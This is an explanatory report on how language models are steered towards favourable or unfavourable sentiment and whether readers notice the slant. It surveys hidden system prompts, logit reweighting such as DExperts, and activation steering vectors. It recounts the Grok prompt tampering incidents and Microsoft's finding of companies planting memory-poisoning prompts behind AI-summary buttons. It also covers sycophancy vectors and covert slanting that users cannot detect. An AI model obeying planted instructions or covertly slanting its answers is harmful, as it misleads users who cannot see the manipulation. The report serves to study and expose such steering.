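# Sentiment steering of language models and whether people notice slanted text

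## What sentiment, framing and slant mean in generated text

Sentiment steering means getting a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants, to write more or less favourably about a subject than it otherwise would. A company can do this with a line of hidden instructions, and an outsider can sometimes do it too. A model can also produce slanted text without anyone intending it. People read the results in summaries, chatbot answers and suggested sentences, usually without the source material beside them, so researchers have to study both how slant gets into a text and whether readers notice it.

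A hotel might have forty reviews, of which thirty praise the breakfast or the location and eighteen complain about noise from the bar downstairs, with some doing both. A booking site could summarise them as "Guests love the breakfast terrace and the short walk to the old town" or as "Guests report music from the bar until two in the morning, and thin walls." Both summaries are true, but a traveller may well book a room after reading the first and would probably keep looking after reading the second.

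Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's tone is. It is positive in the first summary and negative in the second. Researchers usually score it with human raters or a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Stance is the position a text expresses for or against a claim, such as the claim that this hotel is worth the money, and neither summary openly expresses one. The summaries differ most in framing, which is the choice of which facts to include and stress, and how to word them. Framing doesn't require saying anything false. Slant is a consistent lean in sentiment, stance or framing across a system's outputs. One cheerful summary therefore doesn't prove slant, but a site would be slanted if it left out the noise for every hotel that paid it a commission.

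### Tone and position

The tone of a text can easily differ from the position it takes. "Bring earplugs, avoid the lift, and book it anyway" is mostly complaint but still recommends the hotel. In a review of the same hotel, "The Marina across the road is the only decent place on the street" counts against the hotel by praising a competitor. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) give a similar political example in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. The tweet praises Bush, but a reader can infer that its writer dislikes Donald Trump, whom it never mentions.

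They also tested how well a tweet's tone predicts its stance. At least eight crowd workers judged the stance of each tweet towards one of five targets, among them atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Some months later, at least five workers per tweet judged the tone alone, without seeing the target. This gave 4,163 tweets with both labels. The researchers then had a program predict the stance of each tweet from its tone label. The program could count positive tone as either "for" or "against", depending on the target. It scored 57.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. Giving every tweet the most common stance for its target scored 65.2, and a simple classifier trained on sequences of words and letters scored 69.0.

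When scores are calculated for each of the five targets and then averaged, tone does better, scoring 53.1 against 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance. So tone does carry some information about position. It predicts position worst when a tweet expresses an opinion about something other than the target, as the Bush tweet does. The perfect-tone program scored 33.3 on those tweets, compared with 65.3 on tweets that addressed the target directly.

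Other examples also show that a text's tone need not reveal which side it favours. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is plainly negative about Hillary Clinton but comes from someone who supports her. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points to messages of grief over civilian deaths, which are negative in tone whichever side the writer sympathises with. Sentiment scores alone could therefore give the same negative average for answers about that war from a chatbot that favoured one side and from one that favoured neither.

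A text can lack a clear stance without being neutral. Mohammad and colleagues gave annotators separate options for "the writer is neutral" and "there is no clue", and the annotators chose neutrality for fewer than 1 per cent of tweets. The hotel summaries also give no clue to the writer's stance, but they would still lead travellers to choose different hotels.

### Framing, with every fact true

The standard definition of framing comes from the study of news. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes it as selection and salience. A writer picks some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Placement and repetition both raise salience. Omission matters as much, since readers of a hotel review that leaves out the noisy bar downstairs can't weigh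 it against the breakfast. Entman also criticizes researchers who add up the positive and negative statements in a text and treat the total as its meaning. Such a tally gives a sentence about noise the same weight in the headline as in the last line, although readers won't.

In the classic experiment on framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. A different group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was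 a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose the first programme. On average, 200 people survive under either programme. Both groups were offered the same two programmes, so the difference of 50 percentage points came from the wording.

Each student saw only one version, so had nothing to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman think people making a decision are normally unaware of the other ways to frame it. They add that even seeing both versions of the disease problem doesn't help a person decide which preference to give up, because neither wording is the correct one. Generated text often has no neutral version either, so a researcher measuring slant has to choose a baseline, such as the source documents or the output of the same model without the suspect instruction.

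A careful reader can recover the other wording of the disease problem by subtracting 200 from 600, but cannot recover the noise complaints from a hotel summary that omits them. Entman treats both rewording and omission as framing, and both fit the definition above, but omission seems harder to notice. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own ideas to it; a traveller who sleeps through anything, for example, will not be put off by the bar.

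Researchers use these terms differently. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measure what they call framing by having a model label each text positive, neutral or negative, which this report calls sentiment. A summary could pass their test by keeping the overall tone of its source, even if it dropped every complaint about fire safety.

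### How a model writes, and why one text may not show the slant

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(logit / T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

Here exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature, which the system's operator sets. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes scores for the next step.

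Suppose the text so far is "Guests found the hotel" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens are possible. With T set to 1 the result is:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| central | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| noisy | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

At a given temperature, the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits. At a temperature of 1, a lead of one point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a lead of two points about 7.4 times. Lowering the temperature widens these ratios. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran their writing assistant at 0.85. At that temperature, the two-point lead would make "charming" about 10.5 times as likely as "noisy". The first token drawn also affects the later ones. After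 "noisy", tokens about bars and thin walls become more likely, and the whole summary may focus on noise.

The same model, given the same reviews, will write a friendly summary on most runs and a grumpy one on some. Its slant is therefore a property of the whole distribution of texts it might produce. With the temperature set close to zero, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token. This removes most of the variation between runs, but the outputs still vary with what people ask.

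Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant to argue strongly for one side. Raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side and 8 per cent were balanced, so even a deliberately strong slant was absent from about one in seven. When the model only finished a sentence that a participant had begun, the share taking the intended side fell to 62 per cent. Weaker slants are harder to detect, especially for an ordinary user, who may see only one summary. If a system wrote favourable summaries 60 per cent of the time where an even-handed one would do so half the time, an auditor would need about 200 summaries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slant, with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms.

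### Where a slant comes from

Steering is any deliberate intervention that moves a model's output towards a chosen sentiment, stance or framing. A user who asks a chatbot for a glowing reference is knowingly steering it. Cases where the reader had no part in the steering are harder.

Often the person steering is the operator, meaning whoever builds the model into a product and writes its standing instructions. Jakesch and colleagues acted as operators when their software added an instruction, hidden from participants, before each suggestion, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society or why it is bad. An outsider can't change those settings and must influence the model another way. The owner of the noisy hotel might post a review with a sentence telling summarising software to praise the rooms, or publish many flattering web pages in the hope that a developer will train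 a model on them.

Default slant is slant that a model introduces without being asked to. Alessa and colleagues had several models summarise interviews and product reviews, with no request to alter the tone. In roughly a fifth of cases, the summary had a different sentiment label from its source.

A reader can rarely tell these sources of slant apart from the text alone. The sunny hotel summary could result from a commission deal, a planted review or marketing copy in the training data. But the remedies differ. An operator that slants its own system knows it has done so, and a rule could require it to disclose this. When an outsider has steered the system, the operator may know no more than its customers. When the slant is a default, it may be that nobody knows about it, and the only way to find out is to measure.

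### Seeing the slant and seeing its effect

Experiments on slanted text often conflate slant awareness with influence awareness. Slant awareness is people recognising that a text leans one way, and influence awareness is their recognising that it changed what they wrote, chose or thought. A person can have one without the other. For example, a traveller might see that a hotel summary is advertising and still book the room believing that the summary made no difference. Another might recognise that the summary settled their choice without suspecting that it left anything out.

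After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and separately whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Users of slanted assistants often call them balanced, but there is some doubt about what a "yes" to the first question means, because a person might find a suggestion reasonable but lopsided and the question doesn't let them rate the two qualities separately.

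Influence awareness is harder to score, because the researcher must first establish that there was an influence, usually by comparing groups. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 people to write about social media with an assistant that favoured it (508 people), with one that criticised it (491), or with no assistant (507, the control group). Random assignment means that the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the assistant. To compare results measured on different scales, researchers use the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In this experiment, raters scored sentences from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). Each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by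 about 0.29, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.5.

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Jakesch and colleagues call their 0.5 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average assisted writer is further in the direction the assistant favoured than about 69 per cent of the control group. For a d of 0.2, the figure is about 58 per cent. The experiment found effects of about 0.2 on attitude shift, the change in the opinion people report. Researchers measure this change against a control group or against the same person's earlier answer.

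With an effect of that size, the groups overlap heavily, and a group average cannot show which individuals changed their views. A participant who denies any influence may be right. Asking for participants' views before the task would help to settle this, but Jakesch and colleagues chose not to, because they feared people would feel bound by their earlier answers. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had believed before the task. The assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some participants seem to have misremembered their original views, which would make it hard for them to notice a change.

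## Steering by hidden instructions and by reweighting word choices

The simplest way to steer a language model is to give it an instruction that the user doesn't see. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. The model continues the combined text, so a line such as "mention the breakfast terrace first and keep complaints short" affects the logits of every token it then writes. An operator can also insert text before a single request, as Jakesch and colleagues did to make their writing assistant favor one side.

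The operator and any employee with permission to edit the prompt have the most reliable access to it. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whoever runs a copy controls its system prompt. Outsiders can only plant instructions in material the assistant processes, as the hotel owner might in a review. Users can rarely check any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as disclosing no system prompts for their most advanced systems as of July 2025. Meta and DeepSeek didn't disclose the ones they used on their own services.

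An instruction can have little effect when the rest of the prompt has the opposite sentiment. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) told T5, a fairly small model designed to follow prompts, to complete sentences with a positive sentiment. When the openings were neutral, meaning that an unsteered model continued them positively about half the time, 68 per cent of T5's continuations were positive. When the openings were ones that the unsteered model had always continued negatively, only 15 per cent were positive. A guest who had already written three sentences about mould in the shower would be giving the model a similar opening. Newer models follow instructions far better, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that a model's built-in tendencies remain hard to override completely, especially when the desired behaviour is far from what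 it was trained on.

### Cases that came to light

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed. It did so even when users asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. The company didn't publish the wording or say who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the answers around the clock.

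People noticed the change to Grok because its answers were irrelevant. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers usually vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had written the response in and accidentally made it appear far too often. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the answers would have been on topic and users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

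A quieter change in February 2025 had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI removed a directive from its prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By then xAI was publishing its prompts, which should have let outsiders trace the cause, provided the published versions matched those in use. But the software developer Simon Willison found that xAI's own account of the incident quoted a line missing from the published history, telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company was updating that history by hand.

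Outsiders have also tried to plant instructions. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants favour those companies. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page, and typically asked the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, so a planted line could affect a recommendation weeks later. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and they spanned more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

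These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many recommendations changed. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells Copilot and security software, so it has some interest in describing the problem as serious and its own defences as good. Still, the prompts are fairly direct evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' recommendations.

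Microsoft's researchers found the prompts by searching for the instructions, without relying on anyone noticing a skewed answer. The report warns that users may not realise anything is wrong, and advises them to check their assistant's stored memories and ask it to explain any suspicious recommendation. Checking the memories seems the better advice, because a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text, which a hidden instruction can slant like any other answer. After the May incident, Grok told users that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, a description that went beyond xAI's statement.

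The known cases of hidden steering were all obvious enough for someone to catch. Grok changed the subject, and the planted prompts contained words such as "remember" that a search could find. A booking site that told its chatbot to be slightly more positive about hotels that paid commission would leave neither clue. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common hidden steering is.

### Changing the scores instead of the prompt

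An operator can also steer a model by changing its logits as it writes, without editing the prompt. Researchers call this decoding-time steering. They developed it largely to make models less toxic, and sentiment became a standard second test. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal this steering, because the prompt contains no instruction for it.

CTRL (2019), a forerunner, was trained on texts that each began with a code, so that a user could later type the code for reviews with a rating of 5.0 and get an enthusiastic review. PPLM (2020) steers an existing model with a sentiment classifier. At each step, it adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the classifier would rate the text as more positive, then recomputes the next token. Han and colleagues found that this took 270 times as long as normal generation. GeDi (2020) uses a second, smaller language model trained with codes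 like CTRL's. For each possible next token, it compares the text's probability under the positive code with its probability under the negative one, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text is to be positive if that token comes next. It then raises the probability of tokens that increase this estimate.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found a more direct way. They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained one copy further on about 4,000 positive film reviews. This copy is the expert. A second copy, the anti-expert, got about 4,000 negative reviews. While the original or "base" model writes, all three models score every possible next token, and the program combines the scores:

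new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers towards negative text. A word like "the" gets about the same score from the expert and the anti-expert, so the subtraction barely changes its final score. The subtraction also removes much of what the two copies learned from film reviews in general. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the positive expert by itself, it tended to write about every subject as if it were a film.

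Suppose the text so far is "The old town was" and only two words can follow, "lovely" and "dull". The base model gives both a logit of 0. The expert gives "lovely" 2 and "dull" 0, and the anti-expert gives them 0 and 2. Expert minus anti-expert is then 2 for "lovely" and −2 for "dull". At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives these results:

| α | New logit, "lovely" | New logit, "dull" | Probability of "lovely" |
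|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 88% |

With α at 0.5, a regular reader might begin to wonder why every old town is described as lovely. At 0.1 few would, because "dull" still appears four times in ten. But a summary involves many word choices. If it contains ten independent choices like this one, setting α to 0.1 raises the chance that favourable words outnumber unfavourable ones to 63 per cent, from 38 per cent without steering. In real text an early "lovely" makes further praise more likely, so the true effect could well be larger.

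Adding to logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can take another form:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the program then rescales the results to add up to 1. A word therefore has little chance of being chosen unless the base model gives it some probability. As a stricter safeguard, Liu and colleagues discarded all but the base model's most probable tokens before combining the scores, keeping just enough to cover 90 per cent of the probability. This protects fluency, but if "lovely" is not among the tokens kept, no value of α can produce it.

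The method needs only the base model's output scores. Liu and colleagues used it to steer a version of GPT-3 away from toxic language through OpenAI's commercial interface, which showed them the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52 to 11 per cent. A company that rents a model could therefore reweight the model's word choices without the supplier's help, if the supplier exposes the scores.

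### Neutral and opposing openings

Liu and colleagues designed a sentiment test that later researchers reused. They had GPT-2 continue sentence openings from the web 25 times each. Openings that led to 12 or 13 positive continuations counted as neutral, and those that led to none counted as negative. Each steering method then had to continue these openings positively in up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scored the results.

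The loss of fluency shows up as higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. A perplexity of 29 means that this model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 29 equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues and from Han and colleagues, who ran the same test on their own method, LM-Steer.

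| Method | Positive, neutral openings | Positive, negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50% | 0% | 29 |
| Instruction to T5 | 68% | 15% | 37 |
| CTRL | 62% | 19% | 44 |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 142 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58 |
| DExperts, large | 94% | 36% | 46 |
| LM-Steer, large | 91% | 41% | 41 |
| LM-Steer, medium | 95% | 57% | 68 |

DExperts nearly always succeeds on neutral openings but fails on most negative ones, even with α at 3.2, far higher than in the two-word example above. That example shows why context matters. Suppose the guest has been complaining, so the base model already gives "dull" a lead of four points. "Lovely" then starts at 2 per cent, and an α of 0.5 raises it only to 12 per cent, compared with 88 per cent before.

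Turning positive text negative is easier. With α at −3.2, DExperts produced negative continuations for 64 per cent of positive openings. Liu and colleagues suspect that positive text is easier to steer away from its original tone than negative text is, though they add that readers may find the sudden negativity odd. They also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of continuations of positive openings and choose the more negative one. The workers chose the DExperts text over those of GPT-2 and three other methods 62 to 78 per cent of the time. They knew what to look for and had another text for comparison, yet they often didn't pick the DExperts text, even though it was steered more strongly than a discreet operator would need.

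LM-Steer changes the step in which the model computes its logits. A model stores a list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and scores the word by how well its embedding matches another list that represents the text so far. Han and colleagues trained a grid of numbers, W, that shifts each embedding e in a direction associated with positive text:

new e = e + ε × W × e

Here ε sets the strength of the steering, as α does in DExperts. The boost a word gets depends on context, because the model still scores the shifted embedding against the text so far. A simpler version that gave each word the same bonus everywhere reached 26 per cent on negative openings, with a perplexity of 99. LM-Steer trains only 1.6 million parameters, compared with 355 million for DExperts. Han and colleagues say it is suited to changes of wording and can't handle persuasion that involves reasoning. So although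 it controls sentiment, there is less reason to expect it to control stance or framing.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, steered the model by changing a word of the prompt instead. Their method, token distribution dynamics, tracks how the model's next-word probabilities change as each word of the prompt is added. To get positive text, it finds the word that most raises the probability of negative words and replaces it with "positive". On neutral openings, this raised the share of positive continuations from 52 to 78 per cent, and the reverse procedure raised the negative share from 48 to 87 per cent. Perplexity hardly changed, rising from 24.8 to at most 26.3. But most of the openings had fewer than ten tokens, so replacing one changed much of the prompt. The effect on a page of hotel reviews would probably be much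 smaller.

### Instructions against reweighting

Most of these results come from GPT-2, which had no training in following instructions. Feng and colleagues found that describing the desired style in the prompt raised GPT-2's share of positive outputs only from 52 to 55 or 56 per cent. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) reports that prompting beat the decoding-time methods on both control and fluency in models that do have this training.

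*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reran a dozen systems on the same openings and used three classifiers to score the sentiment of the results. A plain instruction to LLaMA2 70B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, produced the requested sentiment 91 per cent of the time. GeDi also scored 91 per cent, and PPLM scored 74. The best system, which uses additional training, scored 93. Adding two worked examples to the instruction lowered LLaMA2's score to 82.

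DExperts scored 50 per cent, which is chance level when the target is either positive or negative, and is hard to reconcile with the 94 per cent that Liu and colleagues reported. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code with its default settings, and a program that steered every text in the same direction, whatever the target, would also average about 50. The score may therefore reflect the settings more than the method. Scores also varied with the classifier used, with GeDi's ranging from 81 to 98 per cent across the three.

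Reweighting still does better on models without instruction training. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used no expert models. They counted which words are typical of, say, polite text, and at each step added a fixed bonus to the most typical words among those the model already considered likely. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 77 per cent of the texts had the intended level of politeness, as judged by another model, compared with 57 per cent for prompting and 69 per cent for DExperts. The gap over prompting was much wider for reading level, at 85 per cent against 37 per cent. They didn't test sentiment, though the same counting would work on positive and negative reviews. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) tested sentiment and reports a better balance of positivity and fluency than earlier methods,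 including LM-Steer.

For anyone running a modern chatbot, a hidden instruction is the easy choice and works about as well as the older reweighting methods, at least on openings that don't already lean the other way. Reweighting gives finer control of strength. Liu and colleagues found that sentiment changed smoothly as they varied α, and suggested different settings for "aggressively positive marketing pitches" and "merely friendly chatbots". *Steer Model beyond Assistant* combines the two approaches. Its method scores each possible next token under the operator's prompt and again under a default prompt, then uses the difference to steer, with α setting the strength. An operator could therefore write one hidden sentence and choose how strongly it applies. This takes extra computation but no expert models.

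## Steering through the model's internal activations

An operator can also intervene in a language model's computation between the prompt and the logits. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activation, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The last layer's output determines the logits. Activation steering changes the list partway through the stack and requires no hidden instruction or expert models like those in DExperts.

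The method works because models represent sentiment partly as a direction in the space of their activations. Moving an activation along this direction makes the text that follows more positive, and moving it the opposite way makes the text more negative. The direction forms as the model learns to predict text, without anyone building it in.

### From one neuron to a direction

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), an early example from OpenAI, describes a model trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. The model represented the text so far as 4,096 numbers, one of which tracked sentiment. A simple cut-off on that number classified film reviews correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096.

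Radford and colleagues then held this "sentiment neuron" at a fixed value while the model wrote. At +1 the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one of the negative reviews opened with "Great little item." *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) showed the potential for abuse by using the same method to give fake reviews a chosen sentiment.

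In later models sentiment is spread over many numbers that rise and fall together in roughly fixed proportions, which define a direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for this direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They collected activations on words such as "incredible" and "horrible" in made-up film reviews and tried five ways of finding a direction that separated the positive activations from the negative ones. The simplest was to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. The five directions were 73 to 99 per cent similar to one another, on a scale where 100 means identical, and less than 3 per cent similar to a random direction.

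A direction could match sentiment without the model using it, so Tigges and colleagues also tested the effect of changing activations along it. They paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction. Swapping along the best of the five directions, which they had found by training, flipped the model's classification in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 17.4 per cent for the difference of averages. In another test, they removed the direction from every token at every layer, and the model's accuracy at classifying reviews fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

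These figures support "partly" better than "entirely". Tigges and colleagues are unsure whether they found one universal sentiment direction or a blend of several more specific ones. Their tests all concern tone, and a model might store its position on a claim quite differently.

### Building the vector and adding it

To make a steering vector, an operator runs the model on, say, a hundred positive texts and a hundred negative ones, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

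v = average activation on positive texts − average activation on negative texts

Whatever the two groups of texts have in common cancels out, so the groups need to differ in sentiment and little else. If all the positive reviews were about beach hotels and all the negative ones about airport hotels, v would also push the model towards writing about beaches.

While the model writes, the operator's software adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

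h' = h + αv

Here α plays the same role as in DExperts.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average is (0.6, 0.4) for positive hotel reviews and (−0.4, 0.4) for negative ones. Then v = (1, 0), and the second number drops out because it has nothing to do with sentiment. The model is about to describe the lobby, and its activation is h = (−0.2, 0.5), which leans slightly negative. With α = 0.5:

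h' = (−0.2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.5)

Suppose also that the remaining layers produce either a favourable or an unfavourable word, and that the probability of the favourable one is σ(2 × first coordinate). Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which is softmax for two options. Steering raises this probability from σ(−0.4), or 0.40, to σ(0.6), or 0.65.

An α of 5 would move the first number to 4.8 and raise the probability above 0.999. But in a real model, the later layers were not trained on activations so far outside the usual range, and their output tends to become incoherent.

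*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes the common ways to collect activations. The operator can collect them from a prompt alone, an answer alone or both together, and can use the last token or average over all tokens. The choice of layer also matters, and the middle layers usually work best.

### The first steering results

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, began by searching for vectors that would each make GPT-2 write a given sentence exactly. They nearly always found one in the middle layers, but the search mostly failed at the output end of the model, close to where DExperts works.

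They then collected these vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, and added the difference between the two averages to the vector of a sentence whose sentiment they wanted to reverse. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. "The taste is excellent!" also stayed the same at 0.5 and 1.0, but became a string of words about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0.

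The flip was sudden because Subramani and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a shift in the probabilities stayed invisible until a different word became the most probable. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would show the same shift gradually, as a slightly higher share of tasty desserts. Over the whole test set, their method did about as well as a system other researchers had trained specifically for the task, though worse than the best such systems. It remained competitive with only ten examples of each sentiment.

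In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model using a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a new text. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote an insult, and the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They picked the most striking of three attempts for demonstrations like this, so their larger test is better evidence. In that test, two models had to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment.

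| Model and method | Negative to positive | Positive to negative | Perplexity, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 17.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompt | 36.5% | 30.7% | 50.9 |
| OPT, steering vector | 56.4% | 43.2% | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 41.7% | 13.8% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, steering vector | 66.9% | 26.8% | 15.2 |

The vectors had a higher success rate for positive text, but the unsteered models already turned positive over 40 per cent of the time. Neither direction was consistently easier when measured against that unsteered baseline. On OPT, the vector gained 12 points for positive text and 26 for negative, while on Llama 3 it gained 25 and 13. Steering also more than doubled perplexity and made the continuations less relevant to the reviews they followed. OPT, a Meta model from 2022, was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting it is a weak baseline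 for comparison.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the vectors from hundreds of pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Each pair was a multiple-choice question with two different answers, one showing the target behaviour and one its opposite. The researchers tested seven behaviours in chat models. These did not include sentiment, but they did include sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which is close to stance.

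When a user proposed eating only dessert, the model called it "a great idea" with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. On multiple-choice questions, the same vector did not make the larger of the two models more sycophantic. The average probability of a sycophantic answer went from 0.63 to 0.60, while a system prompt asking for sycophancy raised it to 0.67. Other behaviours responded well, often best when the vector and a prompt were combined. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the score was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both.

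### Vectors against plain instructions

Modern chat models follow instructions well, so an operator has less reason to steer their activations. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B. In one group of tasks, the model had to answer ordinary questions with a particular emotion, such as sadness. The unsteered model conveyed the emotion 4 per cent of the time. A difference-of-averages vector raised this to 53 per cent, and a plain instruction raised it to 69 per cent. Of four other ways of computing the vector, one also scored 53 per cent and three did much worse, including two that barely improved on the unsteered model.

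Guardieiro and colleagues did better by strengthening the instruction. A model's attention mechanism sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, and their method increases the weight of the instruction's tokens by a constant factor. It reached 88 per cent. A rival method of the same kind reached 93 per cent, but at high settings its answers no longer addressed the question and only sounded sad. For an operator with access to the model's internals, a hidden prompt with boosted attention looks like a stronger tool than a vector.

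Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap in *AxBench*. They steered two of Google's Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that got 0 on any of them got 0 overall. Prompting averaged 0.89, compared with 0.24 for the difference of averages and 0.54 for their own method, which trains a steering vector.

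They also tested sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into thousands of narrower features that an operator can turn up or down. These scored about 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of the low score to poor labels for the features. With better labels, the features steered the model far more effectively, though still not as well as a prompt.

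Most AxBench concepts are subjects for the model to mention, and vectors may work better for moods than for subjects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting a Llama model, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. The paper's explanation is that vectors shift dispositions the model already has, including sentiment, but are poor at supplying knowledge. A booking site could probably use a vector to make its chatbot cheerful, but would still need a prompt to make it recommend a particular hotel.

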